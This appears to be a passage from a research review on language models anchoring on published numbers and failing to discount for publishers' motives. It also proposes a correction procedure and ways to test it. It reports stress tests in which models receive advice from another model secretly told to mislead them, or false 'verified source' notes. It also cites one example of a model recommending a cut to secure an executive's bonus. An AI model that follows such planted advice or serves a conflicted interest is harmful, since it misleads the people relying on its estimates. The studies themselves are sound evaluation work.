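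Valencia-Clavijo used a simpler method that treats the model as a black box. He divided the prompt into four parts, ran every combination of them, and measured how much the stated number contributed to the probability of each answer. In one small model, GPT-Neo-125M, a high number usually raised the estimate but contributed less than a low one. This can happen because he averaged the contribution over all 101 possible answers, so the average mostly reflects whether the number made percentages in general more likely rather than whether it favoured high ones.

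### Remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions that were still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Train it on unanchored answers | 33.3 | 37.0 |
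| Compare early and late layers when choosing words (two versions) | 37.5 and 38.5 | 40.0 and 38.0 |
| Have it set a standard for its reasoning, then answer | 24.7 | 40.8 |

With only 100 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The last remedy produced the clearest improvement, cutting anchoring in Llama by ten points. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the two-step questions but increased it on the slot-machine questions, from 35% to 50%. Letting Qwen revise its answer increased anchoring, and so did giving Llama background knowledge.

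Warnings don't seem to help much either. When Bose told the model it was in a study on anchoring, its index on invented quantities rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. Lou and Sun, whose work the November study reviews, found that the stronger GPT models of the time still anchored when told to ignore the number or to reason step by step.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, asked models to value made-up assets after showing them arbitrary starting values. Even when told to act as a rational investor, the models gave valuations that had a correlation of 0.61 with the starting values, compared with 0.43 in the human benchmark. The correlation doesn't measure how far the valuations moved, because they could follow the starting values very closely while moving only a little.

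The November study tested whether asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduces the pull. In the first four rows of its table, this changed the index for random numbers by less than 0.06, but those numbers had hardly any pull to begin with. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it slightly increased the pull of "reliable" numbers, from 0.43 to 0.48.

A follow-up in the same paper suggests that asking for several estimates can make models less accurate. Four models, including Qwen3-8B, had to update a probability after new evidence, much as a reader does after seeing a published number. Their direct answers were off by 5.1 percentage points on average. Asking them to work through the arithmetic cut the error to 0.8 points. Asking for several estimates raised it to 7.8, and asking for weights as well raised it to 10.5. The problems included every figure the models needed, so explicit arithmetic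 may help less when a model has to judge how reliable a number is.

### Forecasting with the analyst consensus

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open models companies' quarterly reports and the analyst consensus, and asked them to forecast earnings per share. In one version the models forecast earnings directly. In the other they chose an adjustment to the consensus, and were told to keep it close to zero unless the report gave strong evidence for a change.

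Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%. Both prompts included the consensus, so this difference measures the effect of the instructions, not of seeing the number.

Matching the analysts did not make the forecasts more accurate. The average error rose by 10.8, apparently in dollars per share, which seems implausibly large. The instructions limited each adjustment to $3 in either direction, so the error of a model that followed them could exceed the consensus error by at most $3. A few extreme cases, perhaps errors in the consensus data, probably account for much of the increase.

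Comparisons with individual analysts are more informative. The adjusted forecasts beat the median analyst about as often as the direct forecasts did, but they beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often, as one would expect from forecasts near the middle of the range. A company's guidance also influences the consensus, so a forecast close to the consensus may have the same slant as the guidance.

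### Following analysts' ratings

Hu and Zhao (2026) show the effect of a stated opinion more clearly with a test called *Fin-Bias*. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each with a rating in its first sentence, and asked models for their own rating of the share as bullish, neutral or bearish. The analysts had rated 72% of the shares bullish and only 0.3% bearish. Based on the shares' later returns, Hu and Zhao classified 30% as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish.

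GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when the prompt included the rating and 87.4% when the researchers removed it. Most of the agreement therefore came from the rest of the report, in which the analyst argues for the same conclusion. Deleting a number or rating from a prompt does not remove its influence if the surrounding text was written to support it.

Hu and Zhao then replaced the real rating with a false one. Models adopted the false rating in 11% to 60% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 34%. Without any rating, GPT-5 had disagreed with the analyst in 12.6% of cases, so it would have chosen the false rating anyway in at most about that share. For Gemma 7B, the least affected model, coincidence could explain all the matches with the false rating. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

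Following the real ratings brought little benefit. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, as were most models that saw their ratings, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words, which may have made the models more independent of the analysts. Removing them raised GPT-5's accuracy from 33.6% to 34.2% and helped several small models by more, but on average no model reached 40%.

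They also trained some of the open models to prefer independent answers, and report that these models copied less and were more accurate. They produced the independent answers by giving a model the actual market result and asking it to reason towards that result, which nobody can do when making a real forecast.

### Where the pull is strongest

A stated number seems to have the most effect where a model has the least knowledge, or at least the least confidence. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models that were confident but wrong could resist a number, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when accurate. People mostly look up reference numbers for quantities that they can't know and a model can't have memorised, such as next quarter's earnings, the price of a painting that last sold 30 years ago, or the cost of a city's first tram line.

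Most of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced. These include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the 2025 tests, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in the study of analysts' ratings, and the small open models in the work on internal pathways. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, from the November study, has a successor. The old results with wheels and slot machines probably overstate how far an irrelevant number would move a current model. The same is less likely to be true of results for numbers with a plausible source, since two of the newest models tested still moved almost halfway towards them.

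When a model knows nothing about a quantity, moving its estimate all the way with the published number can be right, but the estimate's accuracy then depends almost entirely on removing the shading. Suppose a reader would guess 80 with a standard deviation of 100, sees a published figure of 120, and expects it to be 15 too high. If she gives the corrected figure of 105 a weight of 0.98, her estimate should be about 104. A model that repeats the 120 has almost exactly the right anchoring index, but its estimate is about 16 too high.

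## Whether people and language models discount for a known motive

A reader who knows what a publisher wants can usually predict which way it will skew a number, but this helps only if she adjusts her estimate. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people make this adjustment, and researchers have begun similar tests on language models.

### Jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers have to reveal a conflict of interest, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then read an adviser's suggestion before making their estimate.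 They earned more for accurate estimates.

Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the estimators read a note in large bold type about how their adviser earned money. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Error | Amount above the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
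| Accuracy | Yes | $16.48 | −$1.68 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | +$2.00 | $3.32 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | +$6.00 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. An estimator who read the disclosure had to subtract another $4 to be no worse off. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict.

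The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, as publishers do in the model with credulous and wary readers. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, which Cain calls "moral licensing". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied both explanations in later experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011). Sah (2019) repeated that work and found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount more, but also little sign that it made their estimates higher or less accurate. The evidence that listeners barely react to a disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms them.

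Advisers in the original experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor or an auctioneer with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe their own advice, so it is harder for the listener to know how much to discount it.

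### Warnings that name the direction

Cain and Moore also tried telling people which way a number was likely to be wrong. They gave 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, such as a US population of 422 million instead of 281 million. One group read that the figures came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, a second read that the person wanted them too low, a third read that the figures were random, and a fourth got only a vague warning. Students who saw high figures gave higher answers than those who saw low ones, and the warnings had no significant effect. But there were only about 14 students for each combination of figure and warning, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cain lists the experiment as not written up.

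Mock jurors can seem to discount a number while still relying on it. Cain cites an experiment in which a plaintiff suggested damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The judge told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million among jurors given the lower range and $50 million among those given the higher one. Both medians were at the bottom of the suggested range, which looks like a discount for the plaintiff's motive, but the higher range still more than tripled the median award.

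Warnings may work better when the persuader is a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, and a specific one that also told people whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree with a question. Listeners can also give messages too little weight because of risk aversion or general distrust, according to research cited in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026).

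### Large and small investors

Some investors allow for analysts' motives. Stock analysts tend to rate shares too highly, especially if their bank helped the company sell them. According to figures Cain cites, analysts issued about six "buy" ratings for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. With "sell" ratings so rare, a "hold" is probably bad news.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange records to see how investors traded after these ratings. Large traders, mostly institutions, bought after a "strong buy". In an earlier version of the paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, large traders showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They traded as if each rating were one step lower. They also discounted favourable ratings more when the analyst's bank had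 a stake in the share's success. Small traders, mostly individuals, bought after a "buy", did nothing after a "hold" and responded the same way whether or not the analyst's bank had such a stake.

The small traders' inaction after a "hold" is weak evidence that they were naive, because somebody who doesn't own a share can't easily sell it. But they also earned poor returns by following the ratings, which suggests they trusted the ratings too much. They may not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, whereas institutions can afford to find out.

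### A rational model of motivated advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a rational listener. They used a mathematical model from the psychologist Kerem Oktar, a co-author, and his colleagues. The speaker in this model cares about a mixture of two payoffs:

joint reward = λ × (listener's payoff) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's payoff)

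λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker assumes that the listener will take the advice at face value, and favors statements that lead to a high joint reward. The probability of each statement is proportional to exp(β × joint reward), so a larger β means that the speaker chooses high-reward statements more consistently. The listener knows all this and works backwards from the advice to what the speaker probably knew.

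Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buying it is worth 1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The speaker knows which it is and can recommend it or stay silent. With β = 4, λ = 0.5 and no commission, the speaker recommends 88% of good products and 12% of bad ones, so a recommendation raises the chance that the product is good from 50% to 88%. If the speaker earns a commission worth 1, those rates become 98% and 50%, and a recommendation raises the chance only to 66% (98/148).

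| Speaker's benevolence (λ) | Chance the product is good, no commission | Chance the product is good, with commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 51% |

The commission matters most in the middle row. A devoted friend would recommend almost the same products with or without it. A very selfish speaker has little reason to choose carefully without a commission, so their recommendation is of little use even then. A listener who discounted every commissioned recommendation by the same amount would discount the friend's too much.

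### From short scenarios to real advertisements

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. Each model then saw a number from another player, who had an easier picture with the same answer, and could revise its estimate. The models moved less towards the number when the player had offered it as advice than when the models had secretly seen the player's real answer. People did the same, but the difference was small. They moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a secretly seen answer.

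When the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's answer. Wu and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of too much trust. But the other player had the easier picture, and the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, so moving that far may have been sensible.

The second experiment was closer to the calculation above. In scenarios about finance, property and medicine, 16 speakers, ranging from strangers to loved ones, recommended an option. Each stood to gain one of four amounts from the recommendation. The language models rated each speaker's trustworthiness, the strength of each incentive and the quality of the recommended option. Wu and colleagues put the trustworthiness and incentive ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings.

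The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other leading models. Reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

These correlations show that most of the leading models trusted the right speakers more, but they don't show whether the models discounted by the right amount. The test also made motives easy to notice, because each model judged all 16 speakers in one conversation and the speakers differed in little else.

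The third experiment used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" in recommending the product. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in 8, but it never exceeded 0.31. Correlations were also higher for short segments. With one prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest.

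The low correlations do not show that the models believed the advertisements. Every speaker in this experiment had a sponsor, so motives probably varied less than in the scenarios, and that alone would reduce the correlation. The models may also have used details about the product that the rational model leaves out. The models tested are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### A method description outweighs a conflict

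Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested newer models on numbers from several sources. Each of six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley varied how one source, usually an in-house analyst, presented its number, and measured how much the model relied on it:

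reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's number − average of the other sources)

If the analyst puts customer retention at 75%, the other sources average 46%, and the model's estimate is 60%, then the estimate is 14 points into the 29-point gap between them. The model's index of reliance on the analyst is therefore 14/29, or 0.48. An index of 0 means the estimate equals the other sources' average, and an index of 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

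When nobody agreed with the analyst, adding a plausible description of method and valid statistics to a bare number raised reliance by 0.445. Disclosing a conflict of interest raised it by 0.018, or by 0.056 when nobody agreed with the analyst. Based on the retention figures above, the method description and statistics added about 13 percentage points, and the disclosure added about 0.5 points, or 1.6 when nobody agreed.

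Many of the disclosures didn't clearly describe a conflict of interest, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that language models ignore such conflicts. In one, the disease analyst mentioned that the same model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before official surveillance detected it, which is a reason to trust the number. In another, the retention analyst had used the same model when bringing the company in as a possible investment, which only hints at a personal stake. Some disclosures about the other sources were much clearer, such as one saying that an advertising agency had used its results to ask for twice the fee.

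The direction of the shift is also hard to interpret. A model that allows for motive should rely less on the analyst after learning that the analyst has a conflict of interest, and more after learning that somebody else has one. Pradhan and Goley report a single figure without saying whose disclosure it measures, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. Their experiment is good evidence that a description of method is persuasive, but weak evidence that models would ignore a plain statement of motive.

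### Impossible statistics

The same experiment shows that a model can recognise a problem with a number and still rely on it. In some chats, the analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customer accounts. The correct interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%. Compared with a description of the method alone, impossible statistics like this increased reliance about 74% as much as valid ones did across the three subjects.

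All six models nearly always spotted the retention error when they reviewed the claim by itself, but they also criticised every valid claim, so a complaint alone means little. In the chats they questioned the claim much less often, and when they did, they usually endorsed the analyst anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then adopted the analyst's 75% in full. Turning reasoning on or off had little effect on whether the models distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones.

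Pradhan and Goley tried three extra instructions. Asking the models to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. Asking them to check that the statistics were consistent made several models trust both impossible and valid statistics less. The third was a checklist of the types of error to look for. The table shows how much the models relied on the analyst with and without the checklist.

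| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions made the models more distrustful in general rather than more discerning. That is fair for the second instruction but seems too harsh for the checklist, which widened the gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones in all six models. For GPT-5.4, it nearly halved reliance on the impossible statistics and barely changed reliance on the valid ones. However, whoever writes such a checklist has to know what kind of error to expect.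 None of the instructions mentioned motives, so the results don't establish whether a similar checklist about incentives would work.

### Hostile advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where bad advice does damage. The models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best listing in an online marketplace, or pick the code change that fixed a security hole. Another model sent them suggestions, with hidden instructions either to help or to mislead them.

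Misleading advice cut the models' success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. But when asked to rate the suggestions from −1 to 1, the models gave the misleading ones an average of −0.47 and the helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser too readily.

They tried two remedies. The first was to warn the model that the advice could be "helpful or manipulative" and tell it to follow the advice only if it seemed correct. The second was software they call a vigilance harness. In separate conversations, it prompts the model to state what the adviser wants done, how valuable that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The harness then updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness and follows the advice only if that estimate is higher than the model's usual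 success rate on its own.

The table compares each approach with ignoring the adviser, in percentage points.

| Approach | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness therefore comes close to ignoring all advice, good or bad. Its formula starts the adviser's usefulness at 0.5, and one suggestion with a positive v raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v². A model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own will follow that suggestion over its own choice only if v is above about 0.89, far higher than the average value it gives to helpful advice.

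This caution is worthwhile only if enough advisers are hostile. On these averages, the harness would be better than no remedy only if almost a third of the advice was misleading, and the warning only if nearly half was. These thresholds are rough because the experiment had only 24 tasks. The advisers' motives were also hidden, and a model that knew them might do better.

### Official-sounding sources

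Many publishers of reference numbers have a motive and also sound authoritative. Models clearly respond to the authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". The note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models they tested, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models were less likely to accept the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra could suppress deference to sources while leaving most of the deference to users in place, so training a model to disagree with its users may not make it more sceptical of published figures.

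Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that an endorsement changes a language model's answers more when the endorser has more expertise. A small DeepSeek model answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. A physician's correct endorsement raised it by 38. Giving more weight to physicians is reasonable, since they are usually right, but a model that considers only expertise will defer most to experts even when they have a reason to mislead.

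In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims attributed to invented sources. The models generally chose claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the choice, even though repetition adds no evidence. A publisher could exploit this by having its number copied widely.

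### Naming a motive and changing the estimate

How a model rates a source's credibility may not match how it uses the source. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one source when asked but the other when it had to settle a conflict between them.

Models can also mention a motive without treating it as a reason for caution. In one example from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a company's projected operating income was $30,000 short of the target that would earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000. The model reasoned that the cut would secure the bonus. *Loyalty Capture* finds that models can openly present such a bonus as a business reason for a recommendation, rather than as an interest to set aside. Searching the model's answer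 for the word "bonus" would wrongly suggest that it had allowed for the conflict.

Separating facts from claims may help more than a warning. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) studied models that read sales records to decide whether a potential customer was worth pursuing. Statements from people with an interest in the outcome misled seven models in 87% to 97% of cases. Balakavi then extracted the relevant facts and either let the model judge the customer's budget and timeline or computed them separately. Computing them separately improved results by 42 points for an inexpensive model, but by only 2 to 5 points for models that already calculated correctly.

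To discount for a motive, a language model needs an estimate of how much to subtract. If it only notes that the publisher wants a high number, it may still give the same estimate as a reader who assumes no shading. The basic calculation requires the expected shading and the uncertainty, and the motive alone provides neither. The coin-jar estimators had the same problem, because they learned from the note that their adviser wanted a high estimate, but not that they should subtract $6.

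## A procedure for a reasoning system, and how to test it

A reasoning system built on a language model can correct a published number in six steps:

1. Estimate the quantity before seeing the number.
2. Record the publisher, its audience, its incentive and the date.
3. Retrieve the publisher's track record or, if it has none, a reference class.
4. Compute the correction in code.
5. Check the result against a number from a party with the opposite interest.
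6. Report the published number, the corrected one and the reason for the difference.

Experiments on language models support making a separate estimate and using code. The data on auctions, earnings guidance and construction costs support correcting from a track record. The other three steps are reasoned proposals. Theory and some experiments with people suggest that opposed sources help. It is an open question whether recording an incentive improves a language model's estimates, and how well the six steps work together.

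Suppose a vendor claims its software will cut the time a company spends on invoices by 40%, and the company asks the system what saving to expect.

### Estimating before seeing the claim

In a separate conversation that mentions neither the vendor nor its claim, the system prompts the model to estimate how much time such software usually saves. The model's estimate is 20%, with an 80% chance that the saving is between 7% and 33%. An 80% range on a bell curve is about 2.6 standard deviations wide, so the prior has a mean of 20 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

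A separate conversation is safer than asking the model to ignore a claim it has already seen. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Asking the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when that information was missing. Showing them the answer of a fresh copy that had not seen the information brought them closer. But when the models wrote the copy's prompt themselves, they sometimes left in a "he" or "she". Building the question from a template is therefore safer than letting the model edit the claim out.

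Seeing the published number first also makes the model's own estimate less useful. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined the forecasts of four open models with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the outside forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts cut the outside forecasts' error by 3.35%. When the models saw the outside forecast before making their own, the possible improvement fell by about half. An estimate made before seeing the published number can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than that number. Most of these outside forecasters had nothing to sell, so the loss may be larger or smaller when the number comes from a vendor.

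### Correcting the claim

The system records the date and notes that the vendor published the claim, that potential customers will act on it, and that the vendor gains if they expect a large saving. These facts suggest that the claim is too high, but not by how much. The note mainly helps the system find similar vendors and show later that something has changed. For example, if the vendor starts charging customers by the hours they save, its old claims may no longer be a good guide to its new ones.

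Customers have measured actual results for eight of the vendor's earlier claims. The claims overshot those results by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Similar vendors overshoot by 8 points on average, and their individual averages have a standard deviation of 6. The measurements have to come from customers or an independent tester, because the vendor's own case studies could be biased in the same way as its claims. The measurements should also include customers who gave up on the software.

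Eight claims are a short record, so the system pulls the vendor's average shading towards that of similar vendors. The vendor's own record gets a weight of 8/(8 + 81/36), or 0.78, which puts the expected shading at 11.1. The remaining uncertainty about the shading has a variance of 7.9 and the noise has a variance of 81, so the claim gets a weight of 100/(100 + 81 + 7.9), or 0.53. Subtracting 11.1 from 40 leaves 28.9, which is 8.9 above the prior estimate. The system raises its estimate by 0.53 of that difference, to about 25%.

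The answer changes as follows when the system has less evidence about the vendor. In the last row, the system knows only the vendor's incentive and guesses that the shading is about 10, give or take 15. All four rows assume the same noise.

| Evidence about the vendor | Expected shading | Weight | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight past claims and similar vendors | 11.1 | 0.53 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
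| Two past claims (same average) and similar vendors | 9.9 | 0.50 | 25.1 | 7.1 |
| Similar vendors only | 8.0 | 0.46 | 25.5 | 7.3 |
| Incentive only | 10.0 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 8.7 |

Losing the vendor's record hardly changes the estimate. The system subtracts less, which raises the estimate, but it also gives the claim less weight, which lowers it. Losing the data on similar vendors as well makes a bigger difference, because the system then has little evidence of how large the shading is.

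Current models can probably do this arithmetic without code if they reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on classifying invented proteins, where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Models that answered without reasoning broke Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Reasoning models computed the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code, they also came close to the right answer in cases with no exact formula.

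A system should ask for the arithmetic rather than for several weighted estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* found that asking for weighted estimates made models less accurate. Asking for the weights increased the error, but averaging the estimates with those weights instead of equally changed the error by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Code also stops the model from combining the numbers by intuition, which models do badly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that reports 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15. A model that follows Bayes' rule gives its earlier leanings a weight of 1 and then adds the new evidence. On arithmetic, nine models gave their earlier leanings a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, a model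 that had favoured one answer by 9 to 1 would reduce those odds to 3 to 1. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

### Checking with a rival and reporting the result

Suppose a rival vendor has tested the software and reports a saving of 15%. The rival's figures for competitors' products have been 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 for the shading and 9 for the noise. Correcting for this raises its figure to 25%, compared with 28.9% for the vendor's corrected figure. The gap of about 4 points is much smaller than the 16 points that would be normal given their combined uncertainty, so neither party seems to have changed how it shades its figures. Including the rival's figure leaves the estimate at about 25% and reduces its standard deviation from 6.9 to 6.1.

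The system should correct the rival's figure in a fresh conversation that doesn't show the first result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight models gave lower scores when shown low scores from an earlier evaluation. In a separate numerical test with GPT-4.1, a warning slightly increased anchoring, and step-by-step reasoning increased it much more.

The report to the company could read: "The vendor claims 40%. We expect about 25%, give or take 6 points, mainly because its past claims were 12 points too high on average." Including the vendor's figure lets the company redo the correction if it has information the system lacks. The claim is still useful after the discount. If the software must save 20% to pay for itself, the two companies' figures raise the chance that it will from 50% to nearly 80%.

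### Swap tests

Before anybody knows the outcomes, swap tests can show whether the system responds to the right information. The tester changes one thing in the prompt and leaves everything else the same, including the spacing. The tester should invent the publishers and their records, because real publishers already have reputations. The table gives the right answers for the worked case with the rival's 15% figure left out. It assumes that all the publishers except the random-number generator are equally predictable.

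| Publisher | Number | Right estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 40 | 24.7 |
| Vendor, exact repeat | 40 | 24.7 |
| Vendor | 50 | 30.0 |
| Vendor | 30 | 19.4 |
| Disinterested tester | 40 | 30.6 |
| Rival that usually reports 11.1 too low | 40 | 36.5 |
| Random-number generator | 40 | 20.0 |

The prior estimate should be 20 in every row. If it changes with the publisher or the published number, the claim has leaked into the first conversation. If the estimates for the vendor, the tester and the rival are all near 31, the system is not adjusting for motive. If all three are 25, it is discounting everyone as if they were the vendor.

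A claim of 30% from the vendor should lower the estimate slightly, even though 30% is well above the prior estimate. This vendor would typically claim about 31% for software that saves 20%, so a claim of 30% is slightly lower than expected.

The exact repeat measures how much the answers vary by chance. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, changed the labels on multiple-choice options and found that GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after. But 11 of its answers changed, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so a tester who compared only the totals would have concluded that the labels had no effect. Four answers also changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Without that repeat, a tester would have attributed all 11 changes to the labels.

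Each version of the prompt needs its own conversation. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an audit that showed a model several sources for an argument in one conversation, so the audit could not separate the effect of a source from the effect of its contrast with earlier ones. The paper recommends separate requests, many texts and a plan registered in advance.

A large effect from swapping the publisher isn't necessarily a fault. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that read images of news articles, and found that the outlet's brand could outweigh the evidence in the article. Telling the model to consider only the evidence shrank this effect by 89%. That instruction would be a mistake here, because the system has to consider who made the claim to subtract the right amount.

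### Scoring against outcomes

A system can pass every swap test and still be inaccurate, for instance because the record it retrieves is wrong. The final test compares its estimates with the savings customers later measure. Its estimates should also be more accurate than those of simpler methods. The table shows each method's typical error over many cases, if the prior estimate and the record are as reliable as the worked case assumes. The last column is for a vendor that is just as predictable but doesn't overshoot on average.

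| Method | Estimate for the claim of 40 | Typical error, this vendor | Typical error, vendor with no average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the claim as given | 40 | 14.6 | 9.4 |
| Use the prior estimate alone | 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Subtract the expected shading only | 28.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Cut every claim by 25% | 30 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Cut every claim by 37% | 25.2 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Full correction | 24.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

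A 37% cut works almost as well for this vendor as the full correction. But choosing 37% requires the vendor's record, and applying the same cut to the other vendor is slightly worse than ignoring the claim. The full correction is most valuable to a reader who deals with many publishers. Someone who buys from one vendor year after year could work out the right percentage and use that.

Roughly 45 measured outcomes would give a good chance of showing that the full correction beats the prior estimate alone. Showing that it beats the 37% cut would take several hundred. Tiwari and colleagues similarly could not detect a difference between their simple way of combining forecasts and several more flexible ones.

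Their test is a good model in other respects. It went through the questions in date order and used only outcomes already available when each forecast was made. It started by relying on the outside forecast and made no changes until it had 150 outcomes. A source's own record needed 50 outcomes to count as much as the overall record.

Claims about the same product should not appear in both the data used to fit the correction and the data used to test it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fitted a shared correction with a small adjustment for each source, and tested it by leaving out one forecast at a time. The paper notes that other forecasts for the same question could remain in the fitting data, which may make the results look too good.

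### How the procedure fails

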